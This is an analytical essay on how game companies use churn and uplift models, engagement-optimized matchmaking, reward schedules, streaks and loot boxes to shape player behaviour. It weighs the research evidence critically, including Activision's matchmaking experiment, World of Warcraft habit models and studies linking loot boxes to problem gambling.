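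$$\text{lift}(x) = P(\text{quit} \mid x, \text{no offer}) - P(\text{quit} \mid x, \text{offer})$$

Suppose a gift would lower one player's chance of quitting from 90 percent to 89, and another's from 30 percent to 20. A company that uses a churn model to target the players most likely to quit would send the gift to the first player, where it has little effect. Some people may also have a negative lift, meaning that contact makes them more likely to quit, for example because it reminds them of a subscription they had half forgotten.

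No one can observe the same person both with and without an offer, so the company has to estimate lift with an experiment. It makes the offer to a random part of a pilot group, then uses machine learning to estimate how the effect varies with what it knows about people. It then sends the offer to the remaining customers with the highest predicted lift, whatever their risk of quitting.

Ascarza used data from two field experiments, in which a North American membership organization added a gift to some renewal letters and a Middle Eastern mobile phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit. She then simulated choosing whom to contact by risk and by lift (Grewal 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*). According to the American Marketing Association, which publishes the journal, choosing by lift reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing by risk. In some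 cases, contacting the highest-risk customers increased churn.

The distinction still applies to games, although neither company made them and targeting by risk can work, as it did when the easier boards kept some at-risk players. It also matters for whether retention efforts serve people, because lift measures only whether an offer changes what someone does. One player might stay because the company fixed a level that had been annoying her for a week. Another might be trying to cut down and find that he can't turn down free coins. Both have a high lift, so a system that targets lift will select both. Better targeting could make this worse, because a company that estimates lift well will choose the second player for being easy to influence, whereas a gift sent to everybody would reach him only by accident.

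### Pairing players by churn risk

In an online game where people play each other, a company can influence whether they win without changing the game, by choosing their opponents. Matchmaking, the automatic choice of opponents or teammates, usually aims for a fair contest between people of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), short for "engagement optimized matchmaking," proposed choosing opponents to keep people playing instead. Most of the team worked at Electronic Arts.

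Let $c_{i,j}$ be the chance that player $i$ churns after playing against player $j$. With a pool of people waiting for one-on-one matches, the system looks for the set of pairs $M$ that makes total churn risk as small as possible:

$$M^* = \arg\min_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left( c_{i,j} + c_{j,i} \right)$$

The matchmaking system has three parts. A skill model estimates each player's chance of winning against every possible opponent. A churn model estimates how likely each player is to stop playing after a win, a loss or a draw, given their recent matches. Together, these estimates give the total risk of quitting for every possible pair. A matching algorithm then picks the set of pairs with the lowest total risk. There are more than $10^{78}$ ways to pair up 100 people, but mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to solve this problem, called minimum-weight perfect matching, without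 trying them all.

The churn figures show what such a system would do. Chen and colleagues looked at players of a popular Electronic Arts game and worked out how many stopped for at least seven days after each run of three results:

| Last three results | Stopped for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

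Suppose Ana has just lost twice and Ben has just won twice. If Ana beats Ben, her risk of quitting is about 2.65 percent and his is 4.9, for a total of about 7.6. If Ben wins, her risk is 5.1 and his is 3.7, for a total of 8.8. To keep more people playing, the company would prefer Ana to win, because a win lowers her risk by about 2.45 points but Ben's by only 1.2.

The system can match Ana with someone she is likely to beat. Suppose Ana and Amir are strong players who have both lost twice, and Ben and Bea are weaker players who have both won twice. Matching by skill would pair Ana with Amir and Ben with Bea. Ignoring draws, the four players' risks of quitting would then add up to about 16.4 percent. If each strong player instead meets a weak one and has an 80 percent chance of winning, the total is 15.6 percent. The system would therefore choose two lopsided matches over two close ones,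 probably ending Ben and Bea's winning streaks. In return, the company would keep about one extra player in every 530.

These figures depend on the assumption that the results cause the difference in churn. That's probably partly true, but people who lose three times in a row may also be weaker or newer players, who would have been more likely to quit anyway. The model also treats every win alike, whoever the opponent is, so an easy win over a beginner counts as much for Ana as a narrow win over an equal. Players who noticed the pattern might not value the two equally.

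Chen and colleagues also asked when matching players by skill would be the best policy. If a player's risk of quitting depended only on her next result, they argue, skill matching would be best in a game where two draws carry less risk than a win and a loss, because close contests produce more draws. It would be worst in a game where two draws carry more risk. But in their data, about a fifth of matches ended in a draw regardless of the skill gap. With the draw rate fixed and each win coming with a loss, all pairings would then have the same total risk. The system can reduce quitting through its choice of opponents only because a win matters more to some players than to others.

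### The simulated gains

Chen and colleagues did not report trying the system on live players. They built a simulation from 36.9 million matches that 1.68 million people had played in the first half of 2016. In each round, it filled a waiting pool with players whose skill and recent results came from the real data, paired them up, drew the results at random from the skill model, and then drew at random who stopped playing. The team ran 10,000 rounds for each size of pool and compared the system with three alternatives, including one that did its worst by picking the pairs with the highest total risk. The average numbers of players who carried on were:

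| Pool size | Worst pairs | Random pairs | Similar skill | Lowest churn risk | Gain over similar skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.50 | 51.81 | 52.52 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.39 | 103.97 | 103.96 | 104.24 | +0.3% |
| 300 | 154.57 | 156.09 | 156.05 | 157.50 | +0.9% |
| 400 | 206.65 | 207.09 | 207.43 | 209.37 | +0.9% |
| 500 | 258.21 | 259.65 | 259.24 | 261.19 | +0.8% |

In pools of 200 to 500 players, the system kept about 0.7 percent more players per round than matching by skill. In a pool of 500, that means two extra players. Even the worst pairings lost only three more players than the best ones, so in this model the choice of opponent has little effect on how many people quit. The paper gives gains of 1.1 and 0.6 percent for the two largest pools, but these figures fit the comparison with random pairs, not with skill matching.

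Chen and colleagues suggest that the odd result for pools of 100 arose because chance has more influence in a small pool and there are fewer opponents to choose from. But the simulation decided who quit with the same churn model the system used to minimize quitting, so on average the system should do at least as well as matching by skill. Over 10,000 rounds, chance should produce a gap far smaller than 0.6 players. There may be a mistake in the simulation, in which case the other gains, which are also small, are somewhat suspect too.

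Chen and colleagues calculate that the advantage would compound over 20 rounds within eight hours, retaining 15 percent more players, because $1.007^{20}$ is about 1.15. The arithmetic is right, but very few players last that long. Only about 52 percent carry on after each round, so about two in a million ($0.52^{20}$) would remain after 20 rounds, and an extra 15 percent would raise that to 2.3 in a million. The calculation also assumes that the gain stays the same each round. The few players left after 20 rounds would be unusually keen, and there is no reason to think that the choice of opponent would matter as much to them as it does to the average player.

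The more recent *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei, treats matchmaking as a long sequence in which each result affects what people do next, and assumes that players dislike losing. *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports an analysis of 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess that puts the gain in engagement over matching by skill at 4 to 6 percent. This is well above the 0.7 percent in the Electronic Arts paper, though the two studies measure different things. The model also implies that selling advantages to paying players can increase overall engagement under some conditions, by changing who is evenly matched with whom. As with the Electronic Arts paper, the result comes from a model,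 and nobody has shown that real chess players would behave as it predicts.

Neither study can show whether engagement-based matchmaking changes what people want. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, players respond to wins and losses the same way throughout. Real players might come to expect a win after two losses, or stop caring about wins that come predictably.

### When going to bed counts as a loss

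Only about half the simulated players continue after each round because of how the simulation defines churn. Chen and colleagues used a seven-day window to illustrate the effect of recent results, but in the simulation they counted players as churners if they didn't play another one-on-one match within eight hours. By this definition, someone who plays three matches every evening churns every day, because more than eight hours pass between one evening's last match and the next evening's first.

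About 48 percent of players stop for eight hours after a match, while only 3 to 5 percent stop for seven days. If these figures describe the same game, roughly nine out of ten players whom the eight-hour label counts as lost return within a week.

This matters because the system chooses matches to make the label as rare as possible. Suppose Ana plays three good matches, feels pleasantly tired at eleven and goes to bed. She got what she wanted from the evening, but the system counts this as a failure. If an easy opponent tempts her into a fourth match and then a fifth, the system's score improves, even if she regrets it in the morning.

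Wanting something usually includes wanting to stop at some point. People stop eating when they are full, and that doesn't mean the dinner was bad. But a churn label doesn't distinguish players who have had enough from those who are frustrated or due at work, so a system that reduces churn is designed to keep all of them playing.

Chen and colleagues say that they use the word "churn" by convention and that it need not mean leaving for good. Their framework would also work with a longer window, and a seven-day one would no longer count players as churned when they had only gone to bed. But even a year-long window would count some people who have finished with the game or decided that it takes up too much of their life, and their wish to stop may be one they would endorse on reflection. Runge and colleagues list three things a company can do with a player who is about to leave, none of which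 is letting her stop: give her an incentive to stay, steer her to another of its own games, or pass her on to another company through an advertisement.

Some players do stop because they are fed up, and an engagement system would help those who would be glad of a better match. But the company can't use the label to distinguish them from players who leave happy. Asking players would help. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier team that did this for the shooter *Ghost Recon Online*, collecting feedback after each match and training a neural network to predict how much players would enjoy the next one. Chen and colleagues doubt that a company could collect enough answers this way. Their doubt is reasonable, but an objective based on enjoyment would at least count Ana's evening as a success.

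### Matchmaking and purchases

Chen and colleagues note that their system could just as well maximize spending. In 2017, Activision, which publishes the *Call of Duty* series of online shooters, obtained a patent on matchmaking meant to increase spending. One method it covers is matching a less experienced player with an expert who uses an item the first player might buy. After she buys it, the software can put her into a match where the item is especially useful, so that she feels she made a good choice.

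More than anything else in this section, this method is designed to create a want. A player who never thought about a certain rifle sees someone she admires using it and now wants one. Advertisers have long done the same with athletes and shoes. The second step is more troubling because it manipulates the evidence she would use to decide whether the purchase was worth it. However, a patent only shows that somebody thought of a method and wanted to own it. Activision said in 2017 that the work was exploratory and that no game used it.

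Some players still suspect that *Call of Duty* matches them with owners of expensive cosmetic items to make them spend. GameSpot's *No, Your Call Of Duty Matchmaking Conspiracy Theory Isn't True, Activision Insists* quotes the company's answer from January 2024 that "money spent does not in any way, shape or form, factor into matchmaking." The company's description of the system lists connection quality, waiting time, skill, controller type and several other factors, none of which involves spending. Outsiders can't check the software, so they have only the company's word for this, but there is no good evidence against it either.

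### A live test in *Call of Duty*

The best source for a confirmed test of matchmaking on real players is also from Activision. Its *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes an experiment in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III* early that year. The company loosened, but did not remove, the rules that keep people of similar skill together for half of the players in North America, and kept the usual system for the other half. After a month, it sorted players into ten equal groups by skill and compared the two halves.

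Under the looser rules, fewer players came back within 14 days in each of the nine lower groups, while more came back in the top group. The rate of quitting mid-match rose for 80 percent of players and fell noticeably only for the top tenth. One-sided results became more common for everyone. The weakest 20 to 30 percent got fewer kills per minute, while the best players got more.

So for most people in this game, fairer matches led to more play. This is evidence against the general claim that skill-based matching hurts engagement, and a randomized test on real players deserves more weight than a simulation. It doesn't directly refute Chen and colleagues, because Activision didn't try to pair people by churn risk and the matches were between teams. Their idea could also still apply when matches are fair. Activision points out that about 3 percent of players will lose five even matches in a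 row by chance, and those are the players an engagement system would intervene to help.

The text of Activision's report gives the direction of each group's change but mostly not the size, and Activision itself allows that the main effect may look small. Friends who play together can make the two halves of the test less distinct. Activision also sorted players by their average skill score during the test, and the looser matching may have affected those scores. It predicts that removing skill from matchmaking entirely would drive players away within months, because weak players would leave, average players would become the new weak players, and then they would leave too. This is possible, but a one-month test can't show that it would happen.

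Activision studied enjoyment better than most. It admits that there is no direct measure of fun, and uses playing time, quitting, match results and surveys as signs of it. In the surveys, people reported less fun when matches were one-sided and when quit rates were higher. Both problems got worse for most players under the looser rules, so most players probably enjoyed the game less. This evidence is indirect, but the puzzle experiment had no evidence about enjoyment at all.

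Activision has also tested tighter skill matching. Quit rates fell for 90 percent of players, and the weakest players did better. The company didn't adopt the change because the best players suffered, and it describes this decision as striking a balance. This is some evidence that it wasn't simply minimizing the number of people who quit matches, although keeping the best players happy may also be good for business.

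Activision ran the 2024 experiment without telling the players, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024). This is normal in the industry. Runge's guide for game companies warns that players may see matchmaking tests as unfair, and advises keeping changes subtle and testing noticeable ones on small groups first. There is a scientific reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one, because people who know about a test may behave differently and skew the result. But secrecy also meant that players couldn't say whether they minded being part of the experiment.

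Players don't always ask for the matchmaking that brings them back most often. Windows Central's *'Ping is king'* reports that the developers acknowledged that highly skilled players wanted more varied matches. In October 2025, Treyarch, one of the studios behind *Call of Duty*, announced that *Black Ops 7* would launch with matchmaking that gave little weight to skill by default, a change that many vocal fans had wanted. If the 2024 results carried over, most players would come back slightly less often because of it. Return rates can't show whether the fans who complained were mostly strong players, who gain from looser matching, or whether many ordinary players also prefer an unpredictable mix of opponents, even though they play a little less when they get it.

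## Reward timing and habit in World of Warcraft

A company can change how people play a game by changing when rewards arrive, even if the difficulty and opponents stay the same. *World of Warcraft*, which Blizzard launched in 2004, is an online fantasy role-playing game in which players explore, fight monsters, gain levels and collect better equipment. Players pay a subscription, so Blizzard earns no more from a long session than from a short one. The main study of habit in the game examines reward rules that apply to every player, but a company could use the same kind of model to adjust rewards for individual players.

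### Rewards by count and rewards by clock

A game's reward schedule is the rule that determines when, and how predictably, it gives rewards. The idea comes from the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, whose *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) recorded how animals, mostly pigeons pecking a key for grain, behaved under different schedules. "Reinforcement" here means a reward that makes the preceding behavior more frequent.

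*A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* sets out the basic distinction. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends only on the number of responses. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed, and the next response collects it. Both kinds can be fixed or variable:

| Schedule | Example in a game | What animals usually do |
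|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 20th monster drops a sword | Work fast, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | Each monster has a 5% chance of dropping one | Work fast and steadily |
| Fixed interval | One login reward a day | Pause, then speed up as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | A rare monster returns at irregular times | Work slowly and steadily |

An animal on a ratio schedule earns twice as much by working twice as fast, but on an interval schedule it earns hardly anything extra, because it mostly has to wait for time to pass. Animals respond faster on ratio schedules even when rewards come equally often on both, though psychologists still argue about the reason. Baum (2025) points out in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View* that ratio schedules fail to keep animals working when food becomes too scarce.

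Variable ratios can keep behavior going long after the rewards stop, which complicates the test of whether a want persists once a feature is gone. If every 20th monster drops a sword, a player who has killed 21 without getting one knows that something has changed. But if each monster has a 5 percent chance of dropping one, 50 kills will produce nothing about 8 percent of the time, so she has much less reason to give up. She may carry on for hours only because she can't tell that the swords are gone, so her persistence would not prove that the game had given her a lasting taste for killing monsters.

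John Hopson, then a psychology graduate student, brought these ideas to game designers in his 2001 article "Behavioral Game Design." His follow-up, *The Psychology of Choice* (Hopson, 2002), says that people generally prefer rewards at random intervals averaging 30 seconds to rewards exactly 30 seconds apart, and that a sharp drop in the rate of reward can make players quit. He was soon working in the industry, and *Postcard from GDC 2004* (Sánchez-Crespo Dalmau, 2004) reports that Hopson ended a talk to developers by advising them to make the next monster more interesting than anything else a player could do, such as watching television or going to bed.

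### People are not pigeons

People often respond to reward schedules differently from animals. In *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* (Reed, 2020), 40 students pressed a space bar for points. Each press deducted one point and had a 1 in 10, 1 in 30 or 1 in 60 chance of winning 60 points. Half of the students also counted backwards aloud in sevens.

Students who only had to press the bar slowed down as the odds got worse. This was sensible, because a press gained them five points on average at 1 in 10, one point at 1 in 30 and nothing at 1 in 60. Students who were also counting pressed fastest at 1 in 30, much as animals do. Reed proposes that people normally work out how their effort relates to their rewards, but respond more mechanically when another task occupies them.

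However, the counting didn't change how often students began a new burst of pressing. That depended mainly on how often rewards came. If whole gaming sessions work the same way, rewards might affect the decision to open a game more automatically than the decision to keep playing. It's far from certain that they do, since these bursts were only runs of key presses within a ten-minute task.

People don't always like unpredictable rewards. Kao (2012), in *Reward Preference in Video Games*, built a small role-playing game and let online workers choose between two worlds before each one-minute round. Monsters always gave 10 points in one world and a varying number that averaged 10 in the other. When the varying rewards ranged evenly from 5 to 15, people picked the varying world an average of 2.87 times out of 5. When they ranged from 0 to 20, the preference for varying rewards disappeared. When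 monsters gave 50 points about a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, people chose the fixed world more often and said they enjoyed it more.

In the last version, most kills earned nothing, which makes it the closest to a variable ratio schedule, and it put people off. Points in a one-minute game matter far less to a player than a sword they have wanted for weeks, so the result may not apply to *World of Warcraft*. But it is evidence against the idea that random rewards attract people regardless of the game around them.

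Hopson later came to think that both enthusiasts and critics had greatly exaggerated the power of reward schedules. In *10 Years of Behavioral Game Design with Bungie's Research Boss* (2012), he compared them to a coffee shop's loyalty card, which also gives a reward after a set number of purchases and which nobody considers irresistible. Laboratory animals are usually hungry and have little else to do, but players could choose games that had both fun and a good reward structure. Developers who thought rewards could replace fun were therefore mostly wrong.

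### Measuring when people start and stop

*How Should Firms Manage Excessive Product Use?* (Nevskaya and Albuquerque, 2019) studied *World of Warcraft* players outside the laboratory. A program logged on to the game's server every 5 to 10 minutes and recorded which characters were online, their experience levels and their locations. The sample covered 402 players and nearly 15,000 sessions, about 37 per player, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Using 'World of Warcraft' to cut gamer screen time, increase maker revenue*.

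Such detailed records made it possible to model play in continuous time. A daily total of 100 minutes could be one long session or four short ones, and a model of daily totals can't distinguish them. A continuous-time model can assign each person a probability of starting at any moment when she isn't playing, and of stopping at any moment when she is. If her chance of starting is 5 percent an hour, the average gap before her next session is 20 hours. If a recent session doubles that chance, the average gap falls to 10 hours.

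*A Continuous Time Model of Product Usage* (Albuquerque and Nevskaya, 2012) presents an early version of the model, which includes four influences on play: a person's own motivation, the game's features, the company's rewards, and past play. Past play influences later play through cues, which are things in the situation, perhaps the time of evening or the sight of the game's icon, that a person has come to associate with playing.

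A much simpler model of evening play shows how habit differs from stable taste. Let the value of playing tonight be

$$v(t) = a + b\,h(t)$$

where $a$ is the player's stable taste for the game, $h(t)$ is the strength of her habit and $b$ is how much the habit matters to her. The habit fades on evenings without play and grows on evenings with it:

$$h(t+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(t)$$

Here $d(t)$ is 1 if she played on evening $t$ and 0 if she didn't. Her chance of playing is $1/(1+e^{-v(t)})$, which is 50 percent when $v(t)$ is zero and higher when $v(t)$ is positive.

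Ines has a strong taste for the game and no habit ($a = 1$, $b = 0$). Otto doesn't much care for it but has a strong habit ($a = -1$, $b = 2$). After a long unbroken run of play, Otto's habit strength is 1, so the value of playing is also 1 for both of them. Then something keeps them away for a while:

| Evenings missed | Ines's chance of playing next | Otto's chance of playing next |
|---|---|---|
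| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 38% |
| 7 | 73% | 27% |

An analyst who saw only the unbroken run could not tell these players apart. The gaps reveal the difference.

A gap in play is good evidence only if whatever caused it has ended by the time the player could return. If Otto stopped because of exams that last a month, he will stay away whether or not he has a habit. Friends can also make play look habitual. *World of Warcraft* players often join groups called guilds, and if Otto's guild meets every Tuesday and Thursday, he may log in on those days only to see his friends. Nevskaya and Albuquerque found elsewhere that long-term players in guilds were up to 20 percent more active than those outside guilds.

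The same problem affects simpler studies. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that on a content platform, people returned about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. Either habit or stable taste could produce this pattern. The paper acknowledges that the finding is observational but still includes it in a chain leading from deeper use to better retention.

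The *World of Warcraft* model classified more than two-thirds of players as showing signs of habit. Washington University reports that these players averaged 100.8 minutes a day. It also reports that play typically averages 12.5 hours a week, or about 107 minutes a day, so the habitual players seem to be ordinary players rather than an extreme group. Habit also differs from addiction. The World Health Organization reserves the diagnosis of gaming disorder for play that causes marked distress or significant impairment, and the University of Michigan describes newer research on actual play data that challenges claims of high addiction rates.

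### Changing the rules inside the model

Nevskaya and Albuquerque estimated their model from play under Blizzard's real rules, then changed the rules in the model and calculated what players would do. They did not test these changes in the game itself, so the results are predictions that a randomized trial could prove wrong.

One change delayed rewards, so players had to play longer to earn them. Another limited each person to two hours a day. The two researchers report in INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Online World Less Addictive* that both changes reduced time in the "habituated state" of heavy play and lengthened subscriptions. According to Washington University, combining new reward timing with limits on play would raise revenue while reducing the share of their time people spent on the game.

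Later rewards lead to less intensive play, even though each prize takes longer to earn. The researchers attribute this to players getting through the game's content more slowly and so staying interested for longer. A subscription cost about 50 cents a day at the time, so a player who stayed an extra month would bring in about 15 dollars more, however little she played. A free-to-play company that earns its money from ads has less reason to accept shorter sessions.

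Nevskaya calls this a "win-win," which is fair if people want to play moderately. But people who play less each day can still play more in total if they play for more days. Suppose Ines would have played 100 minutes a day for 200 days, but under the new rules she plays 90 minutes a day for 240 days. Her total rises from 333 hours to 360, and she pays $20 more. Whether she is better off depends on whether she is glad of the extra 40 days, which we can't learn from the model.

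The researchers also simulated messages that told players how long they had been playing and suggested a break. These messages lengthened subscriptions too, but they made play more intensive, apparently because they interrupted people who had not yet had enough. INSEAD's account describes longer sessions of habitual play, but Washington University's describes shorter, more frequent sessions that added up to significantly more playing time for a large group of players.

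The difference may come partly from what counts as a session. Suppose Otto would have played for 90 minutes, but after 40 minutes a reminder sends him off to make tea. He comes back ten minutes later, still keen, and plays for another 70. Each session is shorter than the 90 minutes he would have played, but he plays for 110 minutes in total. In both accounts the reminder fails at its purpose, but a company that judged it only by subscription length would count it as a success.

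These predictions all assume that people would respond to the new rules much as they did to the old ones, but they might not. A player whose session ends after two hours could cancel in annoyance or switch to a different game, and the server's records would not show the switch. Some governments have limited minors' play by law, but a company limiting its paying adults is a different policy. The best test would be to delay rewards for a random half of subscribers and follow both halves for a year.

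### Daily quests, streaks and login rewards

Many games now time their rewards by the calendar. A daily quest is a task that players can complete for a reward once a day, while a login reward only requires them to open the game. *World of Warcraft* has offered repeatable tasks as well as larger goals that take weeks. *Playing to Pay* (2025), a study of Korean mobile games, found daily login rewards in 95 percent of the games it examined. It describes them as a way to build a routine, which also leads players to see things to buy more often.

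These rewards are close to a fixed interval schedule, but a streak adds a penalty for missing a day. Suppose Petra's tile-matching game gives her 10 coins on each of six days and 100 on the seventh, and sends her back to the start if she misses one. Skipping the first day delays the 100 coins by a day, while skipping the seventh delays them by a week. She might therefore log in on the seventh day while on holiday, with no desire to play and no habit of playing, just to avoid waiting another week for the coins.

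So a long streak is poor evidence of habit. Petra's behavior after she breaks one is more informative. If she was protecting the coins, she should be much less likely to log in the next day, when she has little left to protect, whereas a habit should weaken only somewhat after one missed day. Neither pattern would be conclusive, since she may also be annoyed at losing her progress.

In *Daily Quests or Daily Pests?*, Frommel and Mandryk (2022) surveyed 178 people about such rewards in games they played. Some said the rewards motivated them, while others said they feared missing out or found the rewards an obligation or a chore. The survey can't establish how common each reaction is among all players, or whether the rewards caused it.

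Making daily tasks more varied may reduce the tedium without removing the pressure to keep playing. PC Gamer's *Daily quests aren't fun, they're tedious* praises the varied "world quests" in a *World of Warcraft* expansion, four of which take about 12 minutes, and prefers them to the monotonous routine in *Final Fantasy 14*. But it still sees daily quests as a symptom of games that make people feel they must play constantly to keep up.

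The best causal evidence that temporary rewards can have lasting effects comes from a learning app. *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (2023) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen students could compete for prizes in a contest with a leaderboard. During the contest, these students were more likely than the others to complete at least one story a week. They remained more active throughout the 24 weeks of follow-up after the contest, though use fell in both groups.

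Unlike the puzzle experiment, this tested persistence, and the students kept reading. Still, the contest may have introduced them to stories they liked or made them better readers, in which case they kept reading because of what they had learned. It was also a one-off contest for prizes, so it may be weak evidence about a reward that arrives every day for years.

### Whether rewards spoil the fun

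Rewards could also reduce how much people like an activity for its own sake. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some preschool children a certificate for drawing, which the children already enjoyed. Later, when no certificate was offered, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had never expected a reward. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, on the theory that the children came to see the certificate as their reason for drawing.

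If rewards reduce players' interest in a game, a daily quest could make them play more but enjoy it less. The evidence for this effect is mixed. Cameron and Pierce (1994) combined the results of many experiments and found no general loss of interest after rewards. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments and found that tangible rewards reduced interest when people expected them, especially among children, while praise increased it.

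Later work suggests that the drop may be brief. Goswami and Urminsky (2017) found that people did less of a task immediately after payments stopped, but soon returned to their earlier level or exceeded it. They concluded that people mostly wanted a break. In a more game-like test, Mekler and colleagues (2017) added points, levels or a leaderboard to an image-tagging task. People produced more tags, but their interest in the task for its own sake did not change measurably.

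Learning Theories' *Game Reward Systems* suggests that variable rewards let people keep playing for the sake of the game, because they can't predict when a reward will come. This fits part of the 1973 experiment, in which children who received a surprise certificate kept drawing as much as before. But a *World of Warcraft* player who kills the same monster for the fortieth time expects a reward. She is playing to get the sword, even though she doesn't know when it will drop.

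It is also hard to say which rewards in a game count as external. An earlier study by Nevskaya and Albuquerque classified 80 percent of *World of Warcraft* players as more responsive to rewards they earned during play, according to Olin Business School's *World of Warcraft offers clues to marketers*. Those players may still have loved the game. A better sword lets them fight harder monsters, which may be what they enjoy, whereas a certificate for drawing doesn't make drawing more fun.

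### Telling a habit from an endorsed want

*Gaming Habits and Self-Determination* (Wohn, 2013) treats habit in online games as automatic behavior, distinct from conscious motivation to play. The model of Ines and Otto doesn't make this distinction. $b$ could also be positive if Otto had come to love the game over months of play, so we couldn't tell from a positive estimate whether he acts automatically or has a new want that he is happy with.

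Animal researchers test for habit by making the reward worthless. They train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat as much of the food as it wants, and see whether it still presses. Rats that learned on interval schedules are more likely to keep pressing than rats that learned on ratio schedules. If people are similar, daily rewards might create habits more easily than random drops. But habits are hard to produce in human experiments, and de Wit and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts.

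This test happens naturally in *World of Warcraft*, because expansions often make old equipment nearly useless. Suppose Blizzard announces that next week's expansion will make the sword Otto is hunting obsolete. If he wanted it for its power, he should lose interest quickly. If he keeps killing the monster every evening, habit is a possible explanation, though he may also enjoy the fight or like how the sword looks. Asking him would help rule out those other reasons.

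Players' plans are another source of evidence. Hopson's 2002 article retells the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens, and argues that people choose better when all the consequences are still distant. A game could ask Otto on Sunday how many evenings he wants to play that week and offer to hold him to it. If he repeatedly says two and plays six, he is probably playing more than he would choose on reflection. One such week would prove little, since his plans may have changed or a friend may have come online.

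Even then, the plan shows only what Otto wants in advance, and he could be wrong about what he will enjoy. Someone would need to explain to him how the game had timed its rewards and ask him again after he has played. He might log in on Thursdays out of habit and still endorse wanting to, for example if he says he is glad the rewards got him started because his friends are there.

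## Loot boxes and the wish to gamble

Loot boxes sell the kind of unpredictable reward that *World of Warcraft* players can get just by playing, such as a sword that drops at random. The player pays for a randomly drawn prize and can pay again if she doesn't get the one she wanted. This looks a lot like gambling, and many researchers have asked whether loot boxes lead players to gamble for money.

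The answer matters for the wider question of whether games create wants, because a player who picked up a taste for chance from loot boxes and took it to a casino or betting site would have a want that extends beyond the game. The studies of difficulty, matchmaking and daily rewards could not test whether wants carry over in this way.

### What a rare prize costs

Amano and Simonov (2024), in *What Makes Players Pay?*, describe a typical case, a free Japanese puzzle game that ran from 2015 to 2019. Players fought enemies by connecting gemstones, helped by up to four characters from their collection. The main way to get strong characters quickly was to open loot boxes. One box cost five coins, and 11 cost 50. Players earned most of their coins by playing, but they could also buy them. A common offer was 12 coins for $8.10, so a single box cost about $3.40. The purchase screen showed the chance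 of getting a character of each rarity.

Suppose Petra's tile-matching game sells boxes for $3 each, and each box has a 1 percent chance of containing a rare character. On average, a player would need to buy 100 boxes, for $300, to get one, but the number varies widely. Half of all players would have a rare character after 69 boxes, while 37 percent would still have none after 100, and 13 percent would have none after spending $600 on 200.

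Some games limit this bad luck with a guarantee, which players often call a "pity" system. If the chance of a rare prize is $p$ and the game guarantees one by box number $N$, the expected number of boxes is

$$E = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

With a guarantee at the 100th box, Petra needs about 63 boxes on average, or $190, and can never spend more than $300.

Duplicates raise the cost again. Say there are ten rare characters, all equally likely, and Petra wants one in particular. The guarantee covers any rare character, so nine times out of ten she will get one of the others.

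| Petra's goal | No guarantee | Rare character guaranteed by the 100th box |
|---|---|---|
| Any rare character | 100 boxes, $300 | 63 boxes, $190 |
| One particular character | 1,000 boxes, $3,000 | 634 boxes, $1,902 |
| All ten characters | 2,929 boxes, $8,787 | 1,857 boxes, $5,571 |

A guarantee also changes what it makes sense to do after a losing streak. A player who has opened 90 boxes without winning needs at most ten more, and 9.6 on average, which would cost about $29. Without the guarantee, she would still need 100 on average, as she did at the start. If she keeps buying, she may simply have worked out that stopping would waste most of what she has spent, even if she looks hooked.

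Most of the research concerns loot boxes with a fixed design. The guarantee depends on how many times each player has failed, but the rule and the odds are the same for everybody. A company could adapt the odds or the price to a player model, and the game in Amano and Simonov's study did offer discounts to people opening a box for the first time at certain points. But none of the studies below tested boxes tailored to the individual, so they are evidence about how selling random rewards affects people, and only indirectly about adaptation.

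Estimates of how common loot boxes are vary widely. *Better than industry self-regulation*, a study of disclosure rules in South Korea, reports that they appeared in 2 to 3 percent of console and PC games according to data from the European age-rating body, but in 36 percent of the most-played PC games on Steam according to academic researchers. Governments disagree about whether loot boxes are gambling. Belgium has banned them, while the British government told the industry in December 2026 to strengthen its protections (DCMS, *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, 2026).

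### The link with problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems, such as chasing their losses or borrowing money to bet. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers. About 5 percent of the variation in loot box spending was associated with the severity of gambling problems (eta squared = 0.054), compared with 0.4 percent for other in-game purchases (eta squared = 0.004).

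Those gamers knew the study was about loot boxes when they chose to take part, so it might have attracted people with strong feelings about the subject. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who didn't know the survey's purpose. The result hardly changed, at 0.051. They also withdrew a much larger figure from their first paper, which had said that whether someone was a problem gambler accounted for 37.7 percent of the variance in loot-box spending. *Correction* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) explains that this figure came from a test in an early draft that they had not used in the published version.

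A meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.26 between loot-box spending and problem gambling. This means the two share about 7 percent of their variation, which agrees fairly well with the two surveys. Whether 5 to 7 percent is a lot is a matter of judgment. *Beyond loot boxes* notes that researchers on media effects often treat anything above 4 percent as potentially important to clinicians. Even so, problem gambling does not account for more than nine-tenths of the variation in spending.

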